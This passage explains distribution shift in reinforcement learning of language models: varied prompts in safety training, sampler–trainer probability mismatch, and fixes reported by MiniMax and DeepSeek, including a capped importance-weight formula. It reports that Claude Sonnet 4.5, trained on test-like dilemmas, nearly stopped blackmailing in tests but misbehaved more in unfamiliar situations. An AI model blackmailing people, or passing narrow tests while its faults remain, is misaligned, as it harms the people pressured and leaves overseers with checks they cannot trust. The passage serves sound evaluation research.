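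There is better evidence that variety in the training prompts matters. In some reinforcement learning runs, the researchers kept the users' harmful requests unchanged but added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the task. Behaviour in the agentic tests still improved faster when these prompts were mixed in, by a small but significant amount. The rewards came from the same kind of safety training, so the difference seems to come from making the prompts look a little more like agentic tasks.

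Training a model on the kind of situation used to test it can hide a remaining fault. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in its tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. As with GPT-4o's user trial, the test had become too similar to the training signal to be a reliable check.

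### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

A further distribution shift can arise within reinforcement learning. For speed, large systems often use one program to sample the policy's answers and another, the trainer, to compute the updates. Both programs load the same weights, but they round numbers differently or perform operations in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. These differences multiply over an answer. If the trainer's probability is 0.1% higher for every token, a 1,000-token answer is about 2.7 times as likely under the trainer as under the sampling program. The update then treats the answer as a sample from the trainer's distribution, although it came from a slightly different one.

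In June 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax reported that a mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the sampler and the trainer had kept the reward from rising while it trained its M1 model. It traced the problem to rounding in the model's output layer and fixed it by using more precise arithmetic there. The mismatch can be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference may select a different subnetwork. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said that it records which subnetworks the sampler uses and makes the trainer use the same ones, which it found crucial for stable training.

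Another common fix multiplies each token's update by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; c\right),$$

where the cap $c$ prevents a few tokens from dominating. This is the same idea as reweighting old comparisons for a reward model, but it is easier to apply because the two policies are much closer together. It corrects only the mismatch between the two programs, so an error in the reward passes through unchanged.
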